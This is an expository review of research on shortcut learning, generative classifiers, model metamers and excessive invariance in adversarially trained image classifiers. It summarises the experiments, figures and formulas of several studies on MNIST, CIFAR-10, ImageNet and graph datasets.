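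After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, with a loss of around one billionth. In the test data, where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. Accuracy was about 30% on test examples where the shortcut was wrong, so fitting the noise had not helped with new examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the model relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when the shortcut is large enough, there is enough noise and there are few enough exceptions. This can happen even with more training examples than weights.

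Their remedy is to discourage unequal margins. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to have large margins where the shortcut works and small ones where it doesn't, whereas the perfect feature can give every example the same margin. One of their four losses is ordinary cross-entropy up to a chosen margin u, and beyond that it treats a margin m as if it were

2u − m.

If u is 1, a margin of 3 counts as −1, so cross-entropy penalises it as a wrong answer. Spectral decoupling, the penalty on large logits that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from gradient starvation, is another of the four. Puli and colleagues show that it also works on their artificial data, where an assumption behind the original derivation does not hold.

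The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, for example landbirds over water. The researchers did not use information about the shortcut to train the networks or choose their settings.

| Loss | Blond hair (CelebA) | Birds (Waterbirds) | Toxic comments (CivilComments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Margin limited by 2u − m | 76.7% | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

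Each figure is an average of only two runs, but all four losses did better than cross-entropy on all three datasets. Careful tuning narrowed the gap. When the researchers used group information to choose the settings, ordinary cross-entropy reached 72.8% on CelebA with a high learning rate and strong weight decay. They suggest that such settings also keep margins from growing.

This theory does not cover shiftMNIST, because the pixel there is correct on every training image. A network that uses only the pixel can have the same margin on all of them, so a preference for equal margins does not push it to use the digit itself. Limiting margins works only if the shortcut fails on some training images, while independence cross-entropy was designed to work even if it never does.

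### Modelling the whole input

The most thorough change is to stop predicting the label from the input and to model the input given the label instead. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained image and text generators in this way and used them as classifiers. A generative classifier picks the label y with the highest value of

p(x | y) × p(y),

where p(x | y) is the probability of the input according to the generator for that label. To model the whole input, the generator has to learn the intended feature as well as the shortcut.

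For images, the researchers used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They added noise to a test image, had the model remove it once for each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they put a marker for each label at the start of a comment, had a language model predict the words that follow, and chose the label that made the comment's words most probable.

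| Benchmark and what changes | Standard classifier, shifted test | Generative classifier, shifted test | Standard classifier, ordinary test | Generative classifier, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA (gender) | 50.5% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon (hospital) | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW satellite images (region and year) | 27.5% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
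| CivilComments (groups mentioned) | 53.3% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

The shifted test for Camelyon uses slides from a new hospital. The other shifted figures are for the group with the lowest accuracy. Li and colleagues trained all the models from scratch, and their standard classifier did much worse on Waterbirds than the one in Puli and colleagues' study, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

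The generative image models had 395 million weights, compared with 26 million in a ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did not close the gap. A test with text separates the effect of the loss from that of the architecture more cleanly, because it uses the same network throughout. Accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% when the network predicted the label from the comment and 61.4% when it predicted the comment from the label. It was only 35.4% when the network was trained to predict the comment first, without being given the label, and then the label. In this test, the improvement therefore came from modelling how the input depends on the label, not just from representing more of the input.

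Li and colleagues also measured how much each example changed the weights. In the standard classifier, comments on which the shortcut worked soon had almost no effect, as expected from gradient starvation. Their effect did not fade in the generative classifier, because a model can always make a given text a little more probable.

But a classifier can learn a feature without relying on it. In an artificial dataset with a 90% reliable shortcut, a simple generative classifier ignored the shortcut when the intended feature varied little within each class. When the intended feature was four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted tests. The generative classifier gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, whether or not people would choose them.

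Li and colleagues did not test shiftMNIST, but their account suggests different results for its two versions. If the pixel is missing, the image is about equally improbable under all ten labels, so the digit's shape could determine the prediction. With a shuffled texture, the background would fit one label far better than the others and could easily outweigh the digit. These classifiers also currently require an amount of computation that Li and colleagues call impractically high, because they evaluate every label separately and the diffusion versions need several passes for each one.

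## Testing whether people recognise images that a model treats as identical

Jacobsen and colleagues saw that images with identical logits showed different objects, but they checked this only informally. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran controlled experiments in which 390 people tried to identify images or spoken words that produced nearly the same activations in a network as real ones. They matched activations at many layers to find where a network's invariances diverge from people's. People did little better than chance when the activations were matched at the deepest layers of standard networks.

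### Metamers in colour vision and in networks

The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision. Two lights are metamers if they are physically different but look the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look like pure yellow light. The eye has three types of colour sensor, so it reduces a spectrum of wavelengths to three numbers, and many spectra give the same three. According to *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026), such matches showed researchers that people do not sense wavelength directly. Vision scientists have since used metamers to study texture and peripheral vision.

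The equivalent for a network is a model metamer, which differs from a reference image or sound but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen layer. It therefore belongs approximately to the reference's layer pre-image.

In the classical test, people say whether two stimuli look the same. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) still uses this test, counting a generated scene as a metamer if someone who has seen the original responds "same". Feather and colleagues considered it too strict for their purpose, because a network trained only to name objects may reasonably ignore the differences between two photographs of cats that people can easily tell apart. They instead asked whether people put a metamer in the same category as the original, a test that an unrecognisable image also fails.

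### From noise to a match

To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues ran a natural image or sound through a network and recorded its activations A at one layer. They then started from white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, to reduce the error

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.

Here A′ stands for the activations that the adjusted noise produces, and ‖ ‖ for the square root of the sum of squares. For example, if A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 3.9), the difference has length 0.1 and A has length 5, so the error is 0.02. Each metamer took 24,000 steps. White noise doesn't favour any class, and the procedure doesn't push the result to look natural or to look different from the original.

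A close match at one layer carries over to all later layers, but earlier layers generally don't match.

Gradient descent never brings the error exactly to zero, so the researchers set two conditions for a successful match. First, they compared the activations of 1,000,000 random pairs of training images or sounds, and kept a metamer only if it matched its original better than such pairs did. It had to pass on two kinds of correlation and on the signal-to-noise ratio,

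10 × log₁₀(sum of squared activations / sum of squared differences),

which is about 34 decibels in the example above. Second, the network had to give the metamer the same label as the original. The images that Jacobsen and colleagues calculated with an invertible network needed no such checks.

### Sixteen objects and 793 words

Feather and colleagues recruited their participants online:

| | Images | Speech |
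|---|---|---|
| Originals | 400 photographs | 400 two-second clips |
| Possible answers | 16 kinds of object | 793 words |
| Accuracy from guessing | 6.25% | 0.13% |
| Participants in the analysis | 270, in 12 experiments | 120, in 6 experiments |
| Participants per test of standard networks | 22 and 21 | 20 |

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then saw visual noise, and then clicked on an icon. In the speech test, they typed the word they heard in the middle of the clip. Each person received only one version of each original, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering the photograph.

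The researchers tested ten image networks trained in standard ways, five of them on very large datasets. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the originals, and people recognised them easily. Human recognition declined from layer to layer and ended near chance, although each network recognised its own metamers as accurately as the originals. Many metamers from late layers look like noise. People's answers to them had no detectable pattern, so people did not reliably mistake them for a particular wrong object. Two networks trained to recognise speech gave similar results, and their late-layer metamers sound like noise.

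Feather and colleagues also tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar activations to different views of the same picture. Recognition of these networks' metamers again fell close to chance, so training with labels isn't the cause. Geirhos and colleagues had made networks rely more on shape by training them on photographs repainted in random styles. Metamers from two networks trained this way were just as hard to recognise as those from ordinary networks, so a preference for texture isn't enough to explain the result either.

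Neuroscientists use some of these networks as models of the brain. The first five image networks included those ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well networks predict recorded brain activity. Across 26 image networks, those that scored better on such benchmarks did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

If a metamer of a cat image looks like noise, the network treats as a cat something in which people see no cat, though this does not count as excessive invariance under Tramèr and colleagues' stricter definition. Recognisable metamers prove little by themselves because, as Feather and colleagues point out, a model that copied its input would pass their test without being able to recognise anything.

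### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues gave the metamers of a standard ResNet-50 to 28 other image networks, which generally failed to recognise those from late layers. The other networks should have recognised these metamers if they differed from their originals only in ways that any good classifier ignores, so Feather and colleagues conclude that much of a network's invariance is specific to that network and isn't required by the task. Across 219 layers of different image networks, people's accuracy on a layer's metamers correlated strongly with the average accuracy of other networks. Researchers could therefore use other networks to screen new models before testing people.

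People might also have invariances that are unique to each individual. Nobody can check this directly, because making a metamer requires access to all the activations it must match. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to design and training greatly reduced these invariances in networks, so a recognition system can work without many of them. This is a good reason to consider them a fault of standard networks, but it does not show how many of these invariances people have.

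### Adversarial training and inner representations

Adversarial training helped the most. It teaches a network to give the same answer when someone makes a small, deliberately misleading change to the input, but it also affects what the inner layers represent.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) started from a photograph instead of noise. Like Sabour and colleagues, they altered it until its activations matched those of a target photograph, but at first they set no limit on the size of the change. They matched activations in the last layer before the logits. With a standard ResNet-50, the result often still looked like the starting photograph, even though its activations were close to the target's. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the result looked like the target, whichever photograph they started from. It also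 did so when they started from noise, and when the target belonged to a class absent from the network's training data.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from the starting photograph. They could still match the target's activations closely in the standard network, but in the adversarially trained network they could do so only by allowing changes much larger than those used in its training. Their evidence that the results resembled the targets was a set of example pictures, and they did not measure how well people recognised them.

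Feather and colleagues found that people recognised metamers from all five of their adversarially trained image networks significantly more often than those from standard networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. People still recognised metamers from late layers less reliably than ordinary photographs. The test may also overstate how recognisable the metamers are, because someone choosing among 16 icons can often pick the right one for a badly distorted image. Other networks also recognised metamers from the adversarially trained networks more often, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of the invariances peculiar to a network.

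The speech networks usually improved when the researchers applied the misleading changes to the sound wave, and improved more when they applied them to the cochleagram, a representation of the sound's frequencies over time modelled on the inner ear.

A network's resistance to small image changes doesn't seem to be what makes its metamers recognisable. Across 26 image networks, the correlation between the two was 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

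A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet supports the same conclusion. One smooths its activations before reducing their resolution. The other begins with fixed Gabor filters, like those Malhotra and colleagues used against the planted pixel, and adds noise during training. Both resisted small adversarial changes equally well, but people recognised the smoothing network's metamers much more often. The improvement was mainly in the middle layers, and metamers from the final layers remained hard to recognise.

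### How much depends on the search

A search finds only a few of the many possible metamers, and where it starts can determine what they look like. The small invertible network from earlier shows this. It computes the score 2 × first number + second number, and people label inputs by the sign of the second number. To match the score of (1, 1), which is 3, gradient descent always moves in the direction (2, 1):

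| Starting noise | Metamer found | Score | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | (1.22, 0.56) | 3 | plus |
| (0.2, −1.5) | (1.84, −0.68) | 3 | minus |

Both matches are exact, but only the second reveals that the network can ignore a change in the correct label.

Feather and colleagues tried different optimisation methods, which changed how the metamers looked, but people still recognised them poorly. The quality of the match did not predict how recognisable a metamer was. The researchers concede that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly, which could exaggerate or hide differences between networks. Uneven sampling can't account for the main result, because even an uneven sample of real metamers shows that the network has invariances people lack.

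Another objection is that these images look unnatural, and people rarely see anything like them. Researchers visualising what a network has learned often add a penalty that favours smooth images. Feather and colleagues tried this with AlexNet and found that it made metamers more recognisable, though less so than adversarial training did. They left the penalty out of their main tests because it may make an image look natural whatever the network has learned, which would hide the invariances they were trying to measure.

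*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) also describes a penalty with the opposite effect, which steers the search towards matched images that people do not find similar. With this penalty, any network appears to share very little invariance with people. The paper attributes conflicting earlier findings mainly to the choice of penalty and recommends comparing networks without one. On this evidence, adversarial training changes what a search without a penalty usually finds, but unrecognisable metamers still exist.

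In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for the most extreme image changes that leave a network's response nearly the same. They tried to keep the response of one output unit, such as the unit for "cup", steady while making the image as different as possible from a reference image, as measured at another layer. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted 4,096 numbers that a separate network turned into a picture, and used the target network's responses to decide which adjustments to pursue. The method needs no gradients, so neuroscientists might eventually apply it to living neurons.

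When the researchers pushed the images apart at the level of pixels, they mainly changed brightness and contrast. Pushing them apart in a middle layer of the model mainly changed texture and colour, and doing so in a deep layer mainly changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people sorted images that a network treats as identical into 12 categories. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, their accuracy was highest when the images differed in pixels and fell as the researchers used deeper layers. For a standard ResNet-50, accuracy rose with depth. People were always more accurate on the adversarially trained network's images, but the gap narrowed with depth. Adversarial training therefore seems to improve a network's tolerance of simple visual changes more than of changes in what the deep layers represent.

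These images are not strictly metamers. In a test with 77 output units of the adversarially trained network, the response fell by 34% on average. The image generator was also trained on natural images, which biases it towards natural-looking results, much as a smoothness penalty does.

### Metamers of graph networks

The same approach works for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. In the Cora dataset, for instance, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations, and each node's features record which words the paper uses. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the links fixed, started with random features, and adjusted them until the first layer's activations matched those of the original graph.

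With a common design called GCN, the new features for Cora had a cosine similarity of 11.4% to the originals (100% means the same direction), but 96.4% of the nodes kept their predicted label. Across six designs and five datasets, the similarity ranged from 2.3% to 46.3%, and 81.7% to 99.9% of labels stayed the same.

The researchers combine the two figures in a single score. If s is the similarity of the features and m is the share of nodes that keep their label,

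score = s × m + (1 − s) × (1 − m),

with higher values supposed to indicate more appropriate invariance. For GCN on Cora, this gives 0.114 × 0.964 + 0.886 × 0.036, or about 0.14. The score rose when the researchers used adversarial training, added connections that skip layers, replaced ReLU or widened the inner layers. But when s is small, a worse match also raises the score. On the Squirrel dataset, GCN's similarity was only 5.0%, yet its score was 0.19, because only 84.3% of the labels matched. Some of the reported gains could therefore come from less successful searches.

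The study also had no human test. Cosine similarity shows that the features changed, but not that the correct label did, so the evidence doesn't establish that the invariance is excessive. When Xu and colleagues retrained networks on one another's metamers for the PubMed dataset, accuracy on the original test data fell by less than six percentage points, so the altered features must have kept much of the information about the labels.

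Changing the links instead of the features produced no convincing metamers. In two designs, the altered graphs had almost the same structure as the originals by the researchers' measure, but only about 80% of the labels matched. The researchers conclude that structural metamers don't exist for these networks, although a failed search can't prove this.

### Letting people guide the search

Kamao and colleagues object that these methods study human perception only indirectly, because a network first produces the images and people then judge them. In their method, people's answers determine how far each image changes. A network supplies only the directions of change, which the researchers derived from how strongly its features occur together in 1,000 photographs.

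In each trial, a participant saw an original image and an altered version in random order, then one of the two again, and said which of them it matched. The alteration became smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after one mistake. This procedure settles at the size of alteration where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%, so the chance of one correct answer is √0.5, or about 70.7%. Eight people completed 25 trials in each of 54 conditions, which covered three layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and three distances from the centre of gaze.

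People needed larger changes to notice a difference when the directions came from the first layer than when from the two deeper ones. The overall pattern was the same for four measures of image difference. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network's early processing is less like human vision than its later processing.

Feather and colleagues' early metamers were easy to recognise because they were nearly copies of the originals, which explains the apparent contradiction with this result. In the new experiment, the first layer's activations changed before people could see any difference, so the mismatch there is closer to excessive sensitivity. The study used only one network and three kinds of change per layer, and its images appeared away from the centre of gaze, where people see less detail.

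### When the network is right and people cannot tell

Research on unrecognisable images that networks classify confidently is older than model metamers. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an evolutionary search to make "fooling images", which meant nothing to people but which a network assigned to a class with high confidence. The search did not have to match any real photograph. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, describes a related method that starts from a photograph x with the label y and looks for an altered image x′ such that

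distance between x and x′ > ε, and network's answer for x′ = y.

Each step makes the network more confident in the original label. If the image is then closer than ε to the original, the algorithm moves it back out to that distance. On CIFAR-10, the largest ε was 16, which is a root-mean-square change of about 29% of each colour value's range.

In a pilot study, five people viewed images made for a ResNet-18. They could choose one of the ten classes or answer "cannot tell". For comparison, they also saw photographs with random noise of the same overall size.

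| ε | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, altered images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People, altered images | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

The network's score is 100% partly because Borji used only images that the network classified correctly before and after the change. This excluded very few images, because the search almost always succeeded. The human figures are less precise; the last one for altered images rests on 12 judgements, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 25%. Random noise reduced people's accuracy about as much as the calculated changes did, so the unusual part of the result is that the network's answer did not change.

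The altered images still contained some information about the object. At the largest ε, a separately trained VGG-11 classified 48.5% of them correctly, compared with 14.5% of images with random noise. On MNIST, a second network classified 94% of the digits correctly, but on ImageNet photographs, a second network's accuracy fell to zero at the largest distance. With more complex images, the remaining information seemed more specific to the network that had guided the search, as in Feather and colleagues' experiments.

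Borji reports that adversarial training offered no protection, since an adversarially trained network also kept the original label every time. This is compatible with the finding that such training makes metamers more recognisable to people, because a metamer keeps the network's label whether or not people can recognise it. Borji's pilot used only images made for the ordinary ResNet-18, so it did not test whether people would recognise more of the images made for the adversarially trained network.

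Borji also tested whether software could flag the altered images automatically. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of them, but a detector that measured how far the activations before the logits were from those of normal images flagged all of them. When the search for altered images also kept this distance small, that detector flagged none, and the search succeeded almost as often. A close metamer matched at that layer should evade such a detector without this added constraint, because its activations there are almost the same as those of a real photograph.

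## Digit classifiers trained to resist small perturbations

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes to an image, which is a mistake if a change turns one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits by small amounts until people read many of them as other digits, then gave the altered images to several networks. On images with few changed pixels, networks built to resist perturbations matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did. The same five researchers published a first version of these experiments in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019).

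### Measuring the size of a change

An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The experiments mainly use two measures of how much an image has changed:

- **Number of changed pixels:** how many pixels differ, whether by a little or a lot.
- **Largest change:** how far the most altered pixel has moved. As *Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out, a limit on this measure restricts every pixel but not how many of them change.

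Adversarial training sets a limit ε on one such measure and looks for the network weights that minimise

average over training images of [ highest loss(x + δ, y) for any change δ of size at most ε ].

The usual method for finding a bad δ starts from a small random change and moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. It cuts back any pixel that has gone past the limit, then repeats the step. The label y is always that of the original image, so the training assumes that no change within the limit can alter the correct answer.

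Whether a change of a given size alters the digit depends on where it falls. Scattering 25 white pixels around a 3 leaves a 3 with specks, but putting them in the two gaps on its left side may produce an 8. The same problem arises when we measure a perturbation by the largest change to any pixel. Brightening the whole background by 0.3 leaves the 3 easy to read, but brightening only the gaps by that amount begins to turn it into an 8.

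Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched for the closest pairs of MNIST images of different digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair by number of differing pixels was a 3 and a 7, which differed in 63. By this and two other measures, images of different digits were closer than an image and a noisy copy of itself. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, likewise note that two images can look alike without being close by such measures.

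Photographs have the same problem. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of an ImageNet picture labelled "tennis ball" that also contains a strawberry. They measured each change to the picture by the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A change of size 23.2 removed the ball and left the strawberry, while a larger change, of size 24.3, was almost invisible.

### Robustness beyond the class boundary

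Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing the distance measure with a perfect one would be as hard as finding a perfect classifier. Suppose a distance always ranked images of the same digit as closer than images of different digits. We could then classify every new image correctly by keeping one labelled example of each digit and using the label of the closest one. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define a perfect distance by setting it to 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels. Counting the pixels that differ clearly falls short of a perfect distance, because using it to compare new images with ten stored examples produces many errors on MNIST.

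When the distance measure is imperfect, too large a limit makes errors unavoidable. Suppose that, for one image of a 3, the nearest image people would read as another digit is 10 pixels away. A network that classifies every change of up to 25 pixels as a 3 must be wrong about that nearby image. For another 3, the nearest different digit might be 40 pixels away. The same limit is safe for this image, but it doesn't cover changes of 26 to 39 pixels, some of which could still mislead the network. Lowering the limit to protect the first image from excessive invariance leaves the second more exposed to excessive sensitivity.

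A classifier from the 2019 paper is an extreme example. Before classifying a digit, it turns pixels with brightness below 0.5 black and all others white. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so changes of almost 0.5 per pixel rarely affect it, and by the usual test it is very robust. But if we take a 1 and raise the pixels that would complete a 4 to a brightness of 0.49, people see a 4 with some grey strokes, while the network receives the same black-and-white 1 as before.

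Testing with only one kind of attack can miss such faults. Jacobsen and colleagues returned to the task with two spheres, again using a classifier that ignored some of the coordinates. As before, they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. They could also move points along the outer sphere, shifting their length into the ignored coordinates, until the answer changed to "inner". The first attack worked only from the inner sphere and the second only from the outer one, so someone who tested only for excessive sensitivity, and only on the inner sphere, would have found no errors.

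### Turning one digit into another

The researchers' automatic method uses no information about the network under attack, so every network can be tested on the same altered images. For changes to a few pixels, it works as follows:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect all training images of other digits.
2. Rotate those images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, slant them or resize them, and find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. This might be a 3.
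3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy different combinations of these clusters from the 3 into the 8. With three clusters there are eight combinations.
5. Use a network that has learned to generate digits to judge which result looks most like a real one.

Only some of the pixel clusters that differ between an 8 and a 3 affect which digit a person sees. One may be the stroke that closes a loop, while another only makes a tail slightly longer. Leaving out the unnecessary clusters halved the size of the change on average. The final images differed from the originals in a median of 25 pixels, about 3% of the image, compared with 63 pixels between Goodfellow's closest pair of unmodified digits.

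The method is simpler when the limit is on how much any one pixel can change. It picks a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 if the original is a 1, and moves every pixel as far towards the target as the limit allows. The researchers also made some images by hand.

### What people saw and what the networks answered

Forty people labelled the altered digits. In the 2019 account, each saw 100 images, half altered and half ordinary. All participants correctly labelled 98 of the 100 ordinary digits, and more than 90% were right about the other two, so unclear handwriting can't explain the results.

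People gave a new label to 55 of 100 images when the automatic method altered a few pixels, but to only 21% when it could change each pixel by at most 0.3. The hand-made images were far more effective, and people gave a new label to 88% of them at a limit of 0.4.

The published counts for the first attack are inconsistent. The 2020 paper lists 55 images with a new label, 34 that kept the old one and 18 on which people did not agree, for a total of 107. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. The two figures probably reflect different standards. The 48 are images for which at least 70% of people chose the same new digit, whereas elsewhere the researchers counted the most common answer even if fewer than 70% chose it.

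The researchers then compared the networks' answers with people's on the images whose label had changed. On the images with few altered pixels, the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, while the robust networks agreed only 27% to 58% of the time. When a network disagreed, it usually still gave the original digit.

In the 2019 version, however, the undefended network agreed with people only 54% of the time. Two of the robust networks did slightly better, at 56% and 58%, so the claim that robustness makes matters worse depends heavily on the later figure. Two of the robust networks, including the one at 27%, had also been designed for other kinds of change. The fairest example is a network built specifically to resist changes to a few pixels, which agreed with people 38% of the time. The 2019 results for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel show no difference between defended and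 undefended networks, because almost every network was wrong on every image that had changed label.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) provide independent support in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They trained their own small convolutional network and tested it on 100 hand-made images from the 2020 study. It agreed with the human labels 80.0% of the time after ordinary training and 57.9% after adversarial training with a limit of 0.3.

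### A certified network

Adversarial training tests a network only against the changes that an attack finds. Certification proves mathematically that no change within a set limit can alter the network's answer for a given image. One network that Tramèr and colleagues examined had a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. This means that for 87% of the test images, the network provably gives the original label under any change within that limit.

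The network agreed with people on 63% of the images that the automatic method had altered within the limit (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the hand-made images. Exactly 12% of the hand-made images had kept their label, so the network may well have given the original digit every time.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right for every altered image. With a limit of 0.4, a white stroke can darken to 0.6 and the black background can brighten to 0.4, which leaves a contrast of only 0.2. These changes are large enough to fade out one digit and draw another. With a limit of 0.5, every image can become the same uniform grey, so no network could keep the right answer for two different digits.

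### Overly robust features

A network can have a certified accuracy of 87% at a perturbation limit within which people can turn most of the digits into different ones. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to what they call overly robust features, which predict the labels in the dataset but persist through changes to an image that alter its true label.

Their example, in simplified form, has inputs with two numbers. The correct label is the sign of x₁, which is 0.5 or −0.5. The second number, x₂, is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the label with probability

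½ × (1 + 1/k),

where k measures how untidy the data are. People who build datasets tend to leave out odd and ambiguous cases, so k is close to 1 there. If k = 1 + α and α = 0.1, x₂ matches the label 95.5% of the time. In the wider world, with k = 100, it does so only 50.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

We compare a classifier that uses only x₁ with one that uses only x₂. The middle columns show accuracy after the worst possible change to each number, scored as usual against the original label.

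| Classifier | Cleaned data | Changes up to 0.4 | Changes up to 0.6 | Wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x₁ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Uses x₂ | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 50.5% |

With a limit of 0.4, the first classifier is better in every respect. With a limit of 0.6, an attacker can change (0.5, 1) to (−0.1, 1). The first classifier then switches from plus to minus, which the usual test counts as an error, although minus is now the correct answer. The second classifier still outputs plus, and the test counts this as correct. Adversarial training at this limit therefore favours x₂, and the network would seem both accurate and robust in a test on more cleaned data.

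As with the planted pixel, a diagnostic feature predicts the label only because of how someone assembled the data. Here, though, the training method itself rules out the intended feature by requiring an invariance that this feature can't provide. The example proves that this can happen. The certified network suggests that something similar does happen on MNIST, but it doesn't identify which features of real digits correspond to x₂.

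If cleaned data are part of the cause, more varied data should help. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as slightly shifted or rotated ones, and can break the link between an overly robust feature and the label. Tramèr and colleagues found that it helped robust networks only partly. The example suggests why. If we replace x₂ with a random sign in half the training inputs, it matches the label about 73% of the time instead of 95.5%, but at a limit of 0.6 a classifier that uses x₂ still scores far better than one that uses x₁. Adversarial training would therefore still produce a classifier that uses x₂ unless the limit were smaller.

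### Better representations and worse decisions

These results seem to contradict the finding that adversarial training makes a network's inner representations more like human vision, so that people recognise more of its metamers. Tramèr and colleagues reconcile the two by pointing out that they concern different tests. Their own test limits how much the image can change and measures only the final decision. The test in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* matches activations at an inner layer, with no limit on how much the image can change.

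A network can pass a search for matching activations and still be too invariant in its decisions. If someone turns a 3 into an 8 by changing 25 pixels, the inner activations may change noticeably while the network still answers "3". The altered image is then in the decision pre-image of the original but not in its layer pre-image, so the search would never return it.

Engstrom and colleagues recommend training against changes that people are robust to, and argue that the network will then share more of people's invariances. This fits the digit results, because a limit of 0.4 on MNIST allows changes that people are not robust to. But one study used photographs and the other used digits, with quite different networks, so neither shows a single network with both better representations and worse decisions.

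### Training against both kinds of attack

Rauter and colleagues also tried training on images whose digit had changed, using the new labels. They produced 500 of these images with the automatic method from the 2020 study and asked ten people to label them. The table gives accuracy on ordinary digits, on 100 adversarially perturbed digits with a perturbation limit of 0.3, and on the 100 hand-made images labelled by people.

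| Training | Ordinary digits | Perturbed digits | Hand-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then relabelled images | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, then both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the relabelled images after adversarial training restored some agreement with people but removed much of the resistance to perturbations. Training on relabelled and adversarial images together balanced the two better. But no method did better on the hand-made images than ordinary training.

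Which network is best depends on the attacks it will face. If a share ψ of them change the digit and the rest try to mislead the network about an unchanged one, the expected accuracy is

ψ × accuracy on hand-made images + (1 − ψ) × accuracy on perturbed digits.

By this formula, the network trained on both kinds together is the best of the three main options when ψ is between 0.430 and 0.898. Adversarial training alone is better below that range, and ordinary training is better above it.

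The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues used labels assigned by the algorithm instead, accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% for the network that had begun with ordinary training. This makes the remedy labor-intensive, since people would have to check new images for every dataset. The study was small, with 500 extra training images and one simple network, and its results fluctuated during training. At one point the jointly trained network reached 87% on perturbed digits and 76% on hand-made images, but stopping there would require using the test results to decide when to stop.

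### Perturbations that mislead people on CIFAR-10

The limits of 0.3 and 0.4 on MNIST are large compared with the usual 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10 photographs. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treat changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible. They observe that at 16/255 some attacked images partly resemble another class, such as a frog that begins to look like a deer. At 32/255, many images change class altogether.

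They blame these images for the poor results of adversarial training at larger limits, because a network has to learn "frog" for a picture that looks partly like a deer. Raising the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the standard method's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 81.12% to 64.93%. For two of the four methods they compared, the larger limit even made networks worse at resisting changes of 16/255.

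Their own method stops demanding the original label in every case. For strong attacks, it trains the network towards a blend of two of its own predictions:

α × prediction for the original + (1 − α) × prediction for a more heavily altered version.

If the network gives "frog" a probability of 90% for the original image and 20% for the heavily altered version, then with α = 0.5 the target is 55%. Alternate training steps use attacks that must also keep the image similar to the original by a learned measure of visual similarity, and for these the target is still the original prediction. Addepalli and colleagues report better robustness than earlier methods at both limits. But the blend uses the network's own prediction in place of a human label, so it can help only to the extent that the network already responds to the same changes as people do.

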